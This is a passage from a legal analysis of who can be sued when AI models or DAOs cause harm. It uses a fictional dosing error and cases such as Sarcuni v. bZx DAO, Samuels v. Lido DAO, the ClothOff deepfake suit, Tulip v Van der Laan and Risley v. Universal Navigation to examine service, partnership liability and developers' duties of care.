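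The order does not name any individual or account from which the CFTC could collect the penalty, and it is unclear whether the CFTC ever received any of it. Removing a website also does not delete smart contracts from a blockchain. People who know how to use the contracts directly can keep doing so unless someone with the keys stops them.

Large default judgments often run into this problem. In November 2025 the broadcaster DISH won $41.85 million by default from Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had ignored more than 500 notices about customers pirating television. A year later, Van der Sar found in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company's website still welcomed such customers and told them that Ukraine was more tolerant of copyright violations. Orders directed at other companies may achieve more. When 13 publishers won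 $19.5 million by default from WeLib, an online library of pirated books, the judge also ordered hosting companies and internet providers to disable its domains, according to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*.

### Why the same claim would start differently in England

In English law an unincorporated association has no legal personality. It cannot own property, owe a debt or be sued in its own name, so a claimant has to sue people. The Law Commission's 2024 scoping paper on DAOs applies existing legal categories to them. A DAO that uses no registered company may be a general partnership, an unincorporated association or neither, depending on how its members deal with one another. The Law Commission did not recommend a special legal form for DAOs.

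How a claimant sues a group in England depends on whether it is a partnership or an unincorporated association. A partnership has no legal personality, but the court rules let a claimant sue the partners together in the name of their firm. This works only if the members were carrying on a business together with a view to profit. For an unincorporated association, the claimant can sue individual members, or ask to sue one or more of them as representatives of the rest. Everyone they represent must have the same interest in the claim. Members of a DAO may not meet this condition, since someone who voted against releasing a model has a defense that those who voted for it lack.

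English courts also give judgment by default, often settling liability first and the remedy later. *Mktrchyan v 2Trom Media Group* (Fordham, 2026) describes a defamation claim that began in April 2025. The defendants never acknowledged the papers, and the claimant obtained a default judgment in February 2026. The court held a separate hearing about damages and other remedies in July, 15 months after the claim began. A DAO's victim would need more time because, unlike this claimant, they would not have named defendants and would first have to find someone to serve.

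### Suing people known only by a username or a wallet

In the United States, a claimant can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for an early subpoena ordering a company that may know Doe's identity to hand over information. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports, for example, that in 2026 over a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania school and several unnamed AI companies over sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. For Audnai, the anonymous user who uploaded a model for cyberattacks, the obvious company to ask would be Hugging Face, which might have an email address and a record of the internet connections Audnai used. Audnai could have made both useless by using a disposable email account and a service that hides the connection. The time limit for suing may also run out before the claimant finds a name.

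English claimants can sue "persons unknown", and can ask for a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, which makes someone who got mixed up in the wrongdoing disclose who did it. The UK Supreme Court limited claims against persons unknown in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019), which concerned a driver who hit another car and drove away. The court refused to allow the claim because the victim could not name the driver or describe them in a way that would help to find them, so nobody could serve the papers. It contrasted the driver with squatters, whose names an owner may not know but who can receive papers at the building they occupy. Someone who uses a particular account or cryptocurrency wallet is more like the squatters, because a message can reach them there.

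Courts have allowed people to serve court papers through the blockchain itself. Anyone can send, or "airdrop", a token to a wallet without its owner's permission, and the token can contain a link to the papers. In a 2022 New York case, the company LCX claimed that unknown people had taken $8 million from its wallet, and the court let it serve them this way. New York Courts' *People v Unknown Parties in Ownership and/or Control of Digital Wallet Addresses* describes that case and applies the same idea to NFTs, which are unique tokens. England's High Court also allowed service by NFT in 2022, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. Two of the case titles in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting Motion for Alternative Service* (2024), from the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, identify the lead defendant only as the "wallet owner" of a long string of characters.

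The blockchain proves that a token reached a wallet, but not that anybody read it. Fraudsters also send unsolicited tokens, so sensible owners avoid opening links in them. Emailed papers can also go unread. *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a maker of plumbing tools lost its default judgment against a competitor because the emailed papers had gone to a spam filter. Even perfect service on a wallet does not reveal who owns it, so a judgment against that wallet is useful mainly when the claimant can find the owner later or another company can freeze the money in it.

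### The lawsuit against ClothOff

ClothOff is an AI service that turns photos of clothed people into fake nude images. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued its operators in federal court after a classmate allegedly used it on a photo of her at the beach. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that the complaint names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and a brother and sister in Belarus who allegedly developed and run the service. India Weekly's *Teen sues 'ClothOff' developer over fake nude images* reports that she also sued Telegram, the messaging service that hosted ClothOff's bots.

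ClothOff is therefore not strictly ownerless, because it has a registered company and, if the complaint is right, people who could switch it off. But TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* reports that finding the defendants had been a challenge. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that ClothOff's network had also hidden what it was selling from payment companies. Bellingcat's investigators still linked a named company to one account that sold ClothOff's tokens. An operator that wants to be paid has to deal with businesses that keep records, which the anonymous maker of a free model does not have to do.

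The girl had first sued people who used the service, partly to find out what images existed. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that such defendants invoke their right not to incriminate themselves, because the claims rest partly on child pornography laws, and that getting information from anyone then becomes extremely difficult. Identifying the person who used an AI system may therefore be little help in finding out who made it.

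Her lawyers would need the court's permission to serve the overseas defendants by email or through a website. Kalish and Madara, in *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*, set out the three conditions that the US District Court for the District of New Jersey applies. No treaty may prohibit the method, the method must be reasonably likely to give notice, and the claimant must have made a good-faith effort to serve the defendant in the ordinary way. The court does not grant permission routinely, and in a standing order for mass lawsuits against online sellers it asks claimants to explain what they did to find and serve each defendant. Florida's federal courts have been more accommodating in at least some such suits. In its *Order Authorizing Electronic Service of Process*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let a claimant serve a whole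 list of sellers by email or online publication.

The girl wants the court to order the fake images deleted, stop the company from training AI on them, and award her compensation, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. She also wants the service removed from the internet. In 2026 the radio station New Jersey 101.5 said her family was still fighting the case. It is unclear whether the defendants have received the papers or whether the court has entered a default.

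A similar case in California suggests how hers might develop. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of websites that make such images. In Indicator's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Chiu said his office had served eight defendants, two of whom had settled. He expected default judgments against at least three more. His office, despite being large and having its own lawyers, was still trying to serve another.

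Governments can sometimes act without finding a defendant. In 2026, US authorities seized the domains of two deepfake sites, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. The seizures cut off the sites' addresses but did not compensate anyone.

### What the patient in version B could do

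In version B of the fictional dosing case, the patient used the DAO's model through a network of volunteers and has no contract with anyone. If the patient lives in California, the DAO would probably count as an unincorporated association under that state's law, since its members share a name, a treasury and the lawful purpose of releasing a medical or general-purpose model. The patient could sue the DAO in its own name, along with the three identified voters and any number of John Does.

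The patient could probably serve the DAO by delivering the papers to the three voters and posting them wherever the DAO discusses its business. A court would more readily accept this if one of the three had founded the DAO, as Bean and Kistner had founded Ooki's predecessor, or if the members then discussed the lawsuit online.

Jurisdiction is harder. The patient's negligence claim falls under state law, so the nationwide rule that helped the CFTC would not apply. A federal court might not be available, because it can normally hear a state-law claim only if the two sides are citizens of different states. An unincorporated association is a citizen of every state where it has a member, and the patient doesn't know where most members live. A California state court could hear the claim against any voter who lives in California. To hear the claim against the DAO, the court would need evidence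 of a link with the state, such as advertising there, and a free download offered worldwide might not be enough.

If the DAO then stayed silent, the court could accept the patient's claim that carelessness led to the wrong dose, but the patient would still have to prove the $1,000,000 loss. The three voters would have more reason to appear and contest everything, because they might have to pay with their own money. Other courts considered this question of personal liability in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* and *Houghton v. Leshner*.

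The volunteers would be hard to sue even with subpoenas. An internet provider may be able to identify the customer behind a connection, but the patient would first need a record of which machines produced the wrong answer, and the network may not keep one.

With a judgment against the DAO, the patient could try to collect the $200,000 in its treasury, but someone would have to move the money. If the treasury's smart contract pays out only when the holders of most of the tokens vote for it, the three voters might be unable to release the money even under a court order. The patient would then need to identify more token holders, or wait until the money passed through an exchange within a court's jurisdiction.

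## Which members of the group have to pay?

A judgment against a DAO entitles the claimant to money from the DAO's treasury. Whether the members must also pay personally depends on the DAO's legal form. In the United States, the riskiest form for members is the general partnership, which arises by default when two or more people run a business for profit as co-owners. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts, including compensation for people it injures through negligence.

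### What makes a group a partnership

The main cases on DAO members come from California, where section 16202(a) of the Corporations Code contains the test for a partnership. It requires an association of at least two people or companies. Their agreement can be spoken or implied by their conduct.

The members must also carry on the activity as co-owners. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California said the main sign of co-ownership is a right to take part in management, though no partner needs complete control. Sharing profits and losses is further evidence, as is contributing money, property or work. Finally, the activity must be a business intended to make a profit.

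The members can form a partnership without wanting one or knowing that they have. Two friends who open a food stall and split the takings are partners even if they have never discussed it. They can avoid being partners by registering a company or choosing another legal form.

Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can collect the whole debt from any one of them, who can then ask the others to contribute. Before collecting from a partner, section 16307 of the same code requires the claimant to get a judgment against that partner as well as the partnership, and normally to use up the partnership's assets. A judge can waive the second requirement if those assets are clearly insufficient or too hard to reach, as a treasury that pays out only after a vote might be.

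English law similarly makes partners jointly and severally liable for wrongs that one of them commits in the ordinary course of the firm's business, under the Partnership Act 1890. In Germany, people can form a civil-law partnership for any common purpose, even without seeking a profit, and the partners are personally liable for its debts. But a group with no business purpose may instead count as an association, whose members are generally not personally liable.

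### The theft from bZx

*Sarcuni* is the closest of the California cases to an AI harm, because software users sued for negligence. The bZx DAO, the Ooki DAO's predecessor, ran Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's trading and lending software. According to the complaint, a hacker emailed a DAO developer a Word document containing malware in November 2021. The malware gave the hacker the developer's private key, and with it access to users' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used. Users lost about $55 million. The hacker got nothing from the third blockchain, Ethereum, because the DAO had finished installing safeguards there.

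The DAO approved a compensation plan, but nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million said full repayment would take thousands of years. They sued Bean, Kistner, two of their companies and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto.

In March 2023 the court mostly refused to dismiss the case. California rarely allows negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides have a "special relationship". The court found that the complaint plausibly described one, because the software was meant for people like the claimants, hackers had already robbed bZx three times in 2020, and its creators had told users they would never have to worry about theft. The court also found that the missing safeguards were enough to support an allegation of carelessness.

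The court then treated everyone who held the DAO's BZRX token as a partner. Holders could propose and vote on hiring, policy and payments from the treasury, including payments to themselves. The defendants called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law, since it would expose every holder to unlimited liability. The court replied that the DAO's partners had chosen not to register it as a company. It quoted Kistner saying on a public call that the project would be able to do little when regulators asked it to comply, because "we've given it all to the community".

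Kistner, Hashed and AGE stayed in the case. The complaint did not allege outright that Kistner or AGE held tokens, but it alleged that they took part in decisions, which only token holders could do. The court dismissed both of the founders' companies because the complaint did not allege that they held tokens, managed the DAO or shared its profits. The court also dismissed Bean, but Midpage's *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* notes that this was because it lacked jurisdiction over him.

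The defendants also relied on the website's terms of use. The link was in small print at the bottom of the homepage, below at least eighteen other links, and nobody had to click "I agree". The court held that the terms did not bind the users. A DAO that puts a medical disclaimer in a similar place on its model's download page may get no protection from it.

A DAO that ignored earlier reports of wrong doses from its AI model would be in much the same position as bZx was after its earlier thefts. One that had tested the model carefully and received no complaints could more easily argue that it had taken reasonable care. An injured patient would probably not need to show a special relationship, which California, like England, requires for purely financial losses.

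Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes *Sarcuni* as apparently the first ruling to examine in any depth what a DAO is under state law. But the court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the claimant's factual allegations were true and asked only whether they could support the claim. For this reason, Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against reading too much into the ruling. The court neither found anyone careless nor ordered anyone to pay.

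### Lido's four investors

A second ruling, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defines the partners more narrowly. Lido pools people's Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and puts it up as collateral with operators who earn rewards for checking transactions. Lido keeps 5% of the rewards, which would be about $50 million a year based on the complaint's figures. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued because Lido had never registered them as securities.

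One of Lido's three founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Nobody seemed to know where the third was, so Samuels also sued four American investment firms. He accused them only of being partners in a DAO that had broken securities law, not of breaking it themselves.

Judge Vince Chhabria kept three of the firms in the case. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had allegedly helped guide Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had spent $25 million and then used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself, saying it looked forward to "being more active in governance". Chhabria thought Dragonfly was a closer case than the other two.

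The judge dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures. Samuels alleged that Lido had chosen Robot for its expertise and called it a strategic partner, but the only action he alleged Robot took was buying an unknown number of tokens. Samuels could try to bring Robot back into the case if he found evidence that it had taken an active part.

Chhabria provisionally accepted Samuels's theory that a partner must be able to take part meaningfully in governance. Under *Sarcuni*, anyone with a token would qualify, including Samuels. The defendants argued that he was a partner and so equally to blame, but Chhabria saw no sign that Samuels, who held 132 of a billion tokens, had helped to run Lido. Chhabria did not finally decide who counted as a partner. The evidence might show that only the founders did, or that everyone who had voted or held any LDO did.

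The defendants also pointed out that a new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that partners can agree to change this rule, and that Lido's founders had presumably done so when they designed the token. Dolphin CL, a company that appeared in Lido's place, argued that Lido was only software. Chhabria noted that Lido allegedly had a treasury and more than 70 employees.

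Members of a DAO can have conflicting interests in such a lawsuit. A proposal on Lido's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, warned that the investors might focus on getting themselves dismissed from the case and leave the DAO to face the claim alone.

### Compound, and where the cases stand

*Houghton v. Leshner* concerns Compound DAO, which governs software for lending cryptocurrency. Buyers of its COMP token sued the DAO, its founder Robert Leshner, and investors including Polychain and Andreessen Horowitz, again over unregistered securities. In September 2023 Judge Orrick, who had also decided the Ooki case, let the claim proceed because the buyers alleged that the investors had helped design and govern the DAO and bring its token to market. He left the "exact contours of liability" for trial or summary judgment, in which a judge decides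 on the evidence without a trial.

Defendants in both cases then tried to move the claims to private arbitration. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the Compound claimants had bought their tokens on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange whose terms require arbitration. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in October 2025 (*Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC*, 2025). The firm had fought the case in court for 20 months before it asked for arbitration, and Coinbase's terms covered only disputes between Coinbase and its customers. Donoho reports in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (2025) that a similar attempt in the Lido case had failed a month earlier, also because it came too late.

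Neither ruling decided who the partners were. Summary judgment in the Compound case was due in 2026, and it is unclear whether Orrick has ruled. The appeal decision isn't binding precedent, but it suggests that the DAO's token holders could not easily use an arbitration clause in the app's terms, even if the patient in version A had accepted it.

Other claims fail before a court considers whether the members have to pay. In September 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit over two cryptocurrency tokens, M3M3 and LIBRA, without allowing the claimants to try again. Lyon (2026), in *Burwick Law loses LIBRA lawsuit against Hayden Davis*, reports that they had not convinced her that Meteora, a crypto protocol, was an entity they could sue. The claims had several other weaknesses. Samuels did better on this point partly because his complaint described the votes, money and staff behind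 Lido's software.

### Whether a forum post is enough

Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, objected that under the Lido ruling "even posting in a forum" could make someone liable for other members' actions. His firm was one of the defendants, so he had an interest in making the ruling look extreme. DL News reported his objection, along with another lawyer's reply that such fears were overblown.

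The objection has some merit. Chhabria ruled against Andreessen Horowitz partly because it had once expressed a view on what Lido should focus on. But he also relied on its $70 million purchase and its promise to participate in governance, and he dismissed Robot even though it had bought tokens. Someone who owns a few tokens and posts an opinion has far less influence than any of the three remaining firms, and someone who posts without owning tokens would probably not be a partner under either ruling.

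Small holders have more to fear from *Sarcuni*, under which they could be liable without posting anything.

### When a training network is a business

Under section 18605 of California's Corporations Code, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. A group can be a nonprofit association if its main purpose is something other than running a business for profit. It can earn money as long as it spends any profit on its purposes.

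Volunteers who train a model for medical research, accept donations and give the model away would probably qualify as a nonprofit. A network that charges for answers and shares the fees among its token holders would look much more like a partnership. The group's activities would matter more than whether its website calls it a nonprofit.

Many training networks fall in between. Covenant-72B was free to download, but its miners hoped to profit from their tokens. Earning money this way does not make a miner a co-owner. California presumes that a person who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is payment for services. A miner who sells computing power and has no say in the project resembles a contractor. If the miner keeps the tokens and uses them to help direct the project, the argument for partnership is stronger.

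The answer is less clear when a network gives its model away but its members hope that its token will rise in price. A claimant could argue that the members are running the network together to make their tokens valuable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Lido benefited financially from demand for its own token. However, the court was deciding whether Lido had a motive to promote the token, and Lido also earned fees. The members could reply that owning something and hoping its price will rise makes them investors, which is not the same as running a business together.

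Ordinary Bittensor holders would have a good defense because they have no vote on upgrades, but the people who direct a subnet and receive tokens from it would have a weaker one.

### Legal forms that protect members

A DAO can avoid the uncertainty by choosing a legal form that limits its members' liability. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* cites laws in Wyoming and Utah that offer such a form. Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company. The company is then responsible for its own debts, and its members normally risk only what they have put in.

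To register, the DAO must file articles of organization with the state, identify itself as a DAO in its name, and keep an agent in Wyoming who can receive court papers. It must also publicly identify the smart contracts it uses to operate. If smart contracts manage the company, somebody must be able to upgrade them, so immutable programs like the Tornado Cash pools could not manage it. Under the 2021 law, the company dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action.

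In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) as a legal form. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who agree to pursue a common nonprofit purpose and to use this form. It can own property, sue, and be sued. Its members are not liable for its debts or wrongs merely because they belong to it. It may run a business, but must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. It can pay members reasonable compensation for their work, which may include voting.

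A training network could therefore pay its miners and still be a DUNA, but a DAO that distributed fees to its token holders could not be one. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* reports that Jennings pointed to DUNAs in response to the Lido ruling.

Setting up a company alongside the DAO does not by itself protect members from liability. In *Sarcuni*, Bean and Kistner argued that their limited liability companies protected them, but the users were suing them as partners in the DAO. Lido's founders also formed legal entities to run a website, but according to their own documents, those entities did not control the DAO. An investor can reduce the risk by buying tokens through a separate company. The company may then be a partner, but ordinarily only its own assets are exposed.

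None of these forms protects people from liability for their own carelessness. A DAO also has to adopt one before the harm occurs, because registering afterwards does not cancel a debt the members already owe.

The federal changes of 2025 do not provide a similar shield. The main new statute, the GENIUS Act, regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about which tokens regulators should treat as securities or commodities. Donoho describes new guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission on the same question. These changes could affect Samuels and the Compound claimants, who have no case unless their tokens are securities. They would make little difference to a patient suing for negligence, because state law decides whether the DAO's members are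 partners.

### Who would pay the patient's $1,000,000

Suppose that a court in the fictional dosing case finds the DAO negligent and decides that it is a partnership of the 40 people who voted to release the model. The DAO pays the $200,000 in its treasury, leaving $800,000 unpaid. If the 40 voters split that equally, each pays $20,000.

But the patient's lawyers can identify only three voters. If these three split the debt, each pays about $266,667. The patient could instead demand the full $800,000 from the richest. That voter could then seek contributions from the other two, and from the remaining 37 if they are identified.

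| Outcome | Paid by each member who contributes | Total the patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 voters pay equal shares | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Three voters pay equal shares | About $266,667 | $1,000,000 |
| One voter pays the whole remainder | $800,000, before any contribution from others | $1,000,000 |
| Three voters have only $50,000 each | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| The DAO has a valid liability shield | Nothing | $200,000 |

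The voters might not share the loss equally. By default, California partners bear losses in the same proportions as they share profits, and a DAO would probably distribute profits according to how many tokens each member holds. If the three identified voters held 600, 300 and 100 tokens, their shares of the remaining debt would be $480,000, $240,000 and $80,000. These shares affect only what the voters owe one another, so the patient could still collect the whole debt from the holder of 100 tokens.

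It's also uncertain whether the 40 voters are the right group to pay. Under *Sarcuni*, every token holder would be a partner, including those who voted against the release. If there were 1,000 holders, an equal share would be $800. Under the test in the Lido case, the three voters could argue that they held too few tokens to have real influence. They did vote, which the complaint did not allege of Robot Ventures, but Chhabria did not decide whether one vote is enough to make someone a partner.

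When someone bought tokens could also matter. Partners are not personally liable for debts that the partnership took on before they joined. If someone bought tokens after the model's release but before the injury, a court would have to decide which event created the debt.

If the DAO were a nonprofit association or had a valid liability shield, the patient would receive $200,000 from the treasury, which is 20% of the loss. The other $800,000 would have to come from the app's seller in version A, or from someone whose own carelessness the patient could prove in version B. The DAO could qualify as a DUNA only if it had at least 60 members besides the 40 voters.

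## Are the people who wrote, trained or released the model liable after they let go of it?

Even when a DAO's legal form protects its members from the group's debts, they remain liable for injuries they cause through their own carelessness. In the fictional dosing case, suing a careless member may be the patient's only way to recover the $800,000 that the treasury can't cover.

The patient must prove that each defendant had a duty to take care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Damage is easy to prove because the patient suffered a bodily injury and lost $1,000,000. Duty, breach and causation depend on what the defendant did.

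### Authors, miners and uploaders

California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. Judges make exceptions, for example when the injury was hard to foresee or only loosely connected to the defendant's conduct. English judges also readily find a duty of care when someone's actions create an obvious risk of physical injury.

But a model gives out information, and courts have been wary of holding people liable for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A US appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A site that only hosts a model could rely on this ruling. Someone who trained the model and released it is more like the book's author, whom the claimants did not sue.

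Judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose testing the DAO's model on common medicines would have cost $5,000 and cut the chance of a $1,000,000 injury by one percentage point. P × L is then $10,000, so skipping the test was careless. Nobody can measure these probabilities exactly, but under the formula a popular model needs more testing, because the risk grows with the number of users while the cost of the test stays the same.

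The person who uploads the weights usually bears the most responsibility. The uploader chooses to release the model to strangers, and can test it first, add a warning or withhold it. Someone who advertised the model for medical questions without checking any of the doses it recommends would have a weak defense.

A code author is usually less likely to be liable, because most training code works the same way whether a model is learning medicine or poetry. The programmer who wrote the software that compresses miners' changes has no particular reason to foresee that the model will recommend a wrong dose. Liability is more likely for a programmer who wrote the filter meant to block dangerous medical answers and never tested it.

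Miners often contribute little besides computing power. It would be unreasonable to expect Covenant-72B's miners to check for medical errors in the text that Covenant AI gave them. But Teutonic-I's miners chose their own text. If one of them trained on unreliable posts about drug doses to win a duel, a court could call that careless.

To prove causation, the patient must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. An uploader might reply that another model would have given the same wrong dose, or that the app company in version A should have caught the error. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement suggests that the second argument would often protect the developer of a general-purpose model in England. That argument is less useful in version B, where no company stood between the uploader and the patient.

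### What changes when they give up control

Developers have a legal motive to give up control. *Liability with no control*, in the Canadian legal publication National Magazine, discusses an article by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. He believed regulation was leading developers to think "I want to control fewer things just in case". The magazine's writer called the idea that giving up control could limit their liability "terrifying for the rule of law".

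Giving up control of a model is a better defense against a claim that someone should have repaired it than against a claim that they released it carelessly. A mechanic who fits a car's brakes badly is liable for the resulting crash even if he has since retired, but he has no duty to return and service the car. Likewise, an uploader who released a model carelessly stays liable for that decision after deleting the account. Time limits offer only partial protection, because the period for bringing an injury claim usually starts with the injury, not the release. This period is generally two years in California and three in England.

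American courts also recognize that people who created a danger may have to take reasonable steps to limit it. An uploader who learns about wrong doses and still controls the download page could add a warning there in minutes. A court would not require this of someone who has lost access to the page.

Giving up control can itself be careless. Suppose the developers knew about the wrong doses and still locked that version of the model into a service run by an immutable smart contract. The patient could then sue them for making the service impossible to correct.

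Software licenses usually disclaim liability, but these disclaimers don't bind an injured stranger. Under the Apache License, which Covenant AI used for Covenant-72B, contributors are not "liable to You for damages", and "You" means whoever copies, modifies or distributes the work under the license. In both versions of the dosing case, the patient only asked a question through someone else's app or computer and never agreed to the license. Even a patient who had downloaded the model might not be bound. English law prevents businesses from excluding liability for injuries caused by their negligence, and California courts do not enforce waivers of gross negligence.

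The disclaimer could still hurt the app company in version A, which may be unable to recover its losses from the uploader because it accepted the license.

### Whether developers must keep fixing what they control

The nearest English case on a duty to repair concerns bitcoin. In *Tulip v Van der Laan*, Lord Justice Birss (2023) considered a claim by Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright. Tulip said hackers had taken the keys to its bitcoin, which was worth about $4 billion in April 2021. It sued the developers who maintained the software for several bitcoin networks and asked for a patch that would restore its control of the coins. Tulip argued that the developers owed it fiduciary duties, meaning they had to act loyally in its interests, as a trustee does for a beneficiary.

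The High Court rejected the claim in 2022. Mrs Justice Falk thought bitcoin owners had not entrusted their property to a "fluctuating, and unidentified, body of developers". She also thought developers could not realistically owe a duty to stay on and make future updates.

The Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead. Birss began with a modest duty on developers not to add a feature that benefits them at the expense of owners' security. He thought it arguable that they must also fix bugs people report to them, because only they had the passwords needed to change the official code, so an owner who wrote a fix could not install it without them. Requiring developers to write a patch to rescue one owner's coins would go further, but he thought a court might require that too.

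The developers disputed that they had this much power. They said they were part of a large, shifting group and that the people running the network would refuse to install such a patch. Birss left that dispute for trial and stressed that he was not ruling that the duty existed.

In 2024 the High Court ruled in a separate case that Wright did not invent bitcoin, despite his claim, and that he had forged documents. Tulip dropped its lawsuit the same year, before trial, so the case never settled whether the developers owed it anything.

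Birss's reasoning depends on exclusive control, so it fits a training network better than a finished open-weight model. Whoever holds the keys to a Bittensor subnet can stop others from changing its rules, but once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can correct their own copy. Birss also spoke of duties that developers owe "while acting as developers", which suggests that someone who hands over the passwords and leaves no longer has a duty to make repairs. The patient, unlike Tulip, also had no property in the developers' care.

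### Answering for what other people do

A person who helps or encourages someone else's wrongdoing may have to answer for it under secondary liability. *Risley v. Universal Navigation* tested how far this liability extends to people who write smart contracts. Six people bought tokens through Uniswap, a trading program that runs on a blockchain, and lost money to the tokens' anonymous issuers. In a typical "rug pull", an issuer attracts buyers and then withdraws the valuable currency that gave the token its price.

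In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2023), Judge Katherine Polk Failla observed that the buyers had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". They had instead sued Uniswap's developer, its chief executive Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three investors that had allegedly helped to draft the smart contracts, and Failla dismissed the case.

In February 2025 an appeals court agreed that the federal securities claims failed. National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) quotes the court's view that "it defies logic" to hold the drafter of a smart contract liable under securities law for a third party's misuse. The law firm Croke Fairchild adds that the judges found Adams's posts promoting Uniswap "too attenuated" from the purchases of particular scam tokens. But the court told Failla to consider the buyers' state-law claims.

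Failla dismissed the state-law claims too on March 2, 2026, and did not allow another attempt, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims Against Creators*. To be liable for aiding a fraud, Uniswap had to know about that particular fraud and give it substantial assistance. General warnings about scams did not prove that it knew, and the buyers' own complaints arrived after the frauds had happened. Failla compared Uniswap to a bank that a money launderer uses. Doing nothing counts as assistance, according to National Law Review, only if the defendant intended it to help the fraud or consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act.

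*Risley* should help the developer of a general-purpose model if an anonymous user commits fraud with it. It is less relevant to the dosing case, where nobody misused the model. The patient asked an ordinary question and the model gave a wrong answer, so the claim concerns the developers' own carelessness.

The US Supreme Court has also required more than knowledge. In *Grokster* (2005), it held a distributor of file-sharing software liable for its users' copyright infringement because the company had encouraged it, for example by marketing the software to users of Napster, a similar program known for piracy. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their services, and lost. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* quotes the court's requirement of "conscious, voluntary, and culpable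 participation in another's wrongdoing".

The court narrowed copyright liability further in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were pirating music, and a jury had awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but thought the court should have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

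*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not control a patient's injury claim. By analogy, though, its reasoning distinguishes most open-weight models from the one that Audnai advertised for cyberattacks. A hacking victim could argue that Audnai had tailored the model to attackers. Audnai could answer that security testers use such models too, but the advertisement would make that answer less convincing.

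English law puts more weight on a common plan. Under *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), someone shares liability for a wrong if they gave more than trivial help as part of a common plan to carry it out.

### The criminal case against Roman Storm

Failla also presided over the trial of Roman Storm, who helped write Tornado Cash. On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the two more serious counts, conspiracy to commit money laundering and conspiracy to violate US sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025).

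The charge that led to the conviction originally had two parts. Raymond and Akbari (2025), in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*, report that prosecutors dropped the allegation that the business had failed to register with the Treasury. Prosecutors kept the allegation that it had moved money it knew came from crime.

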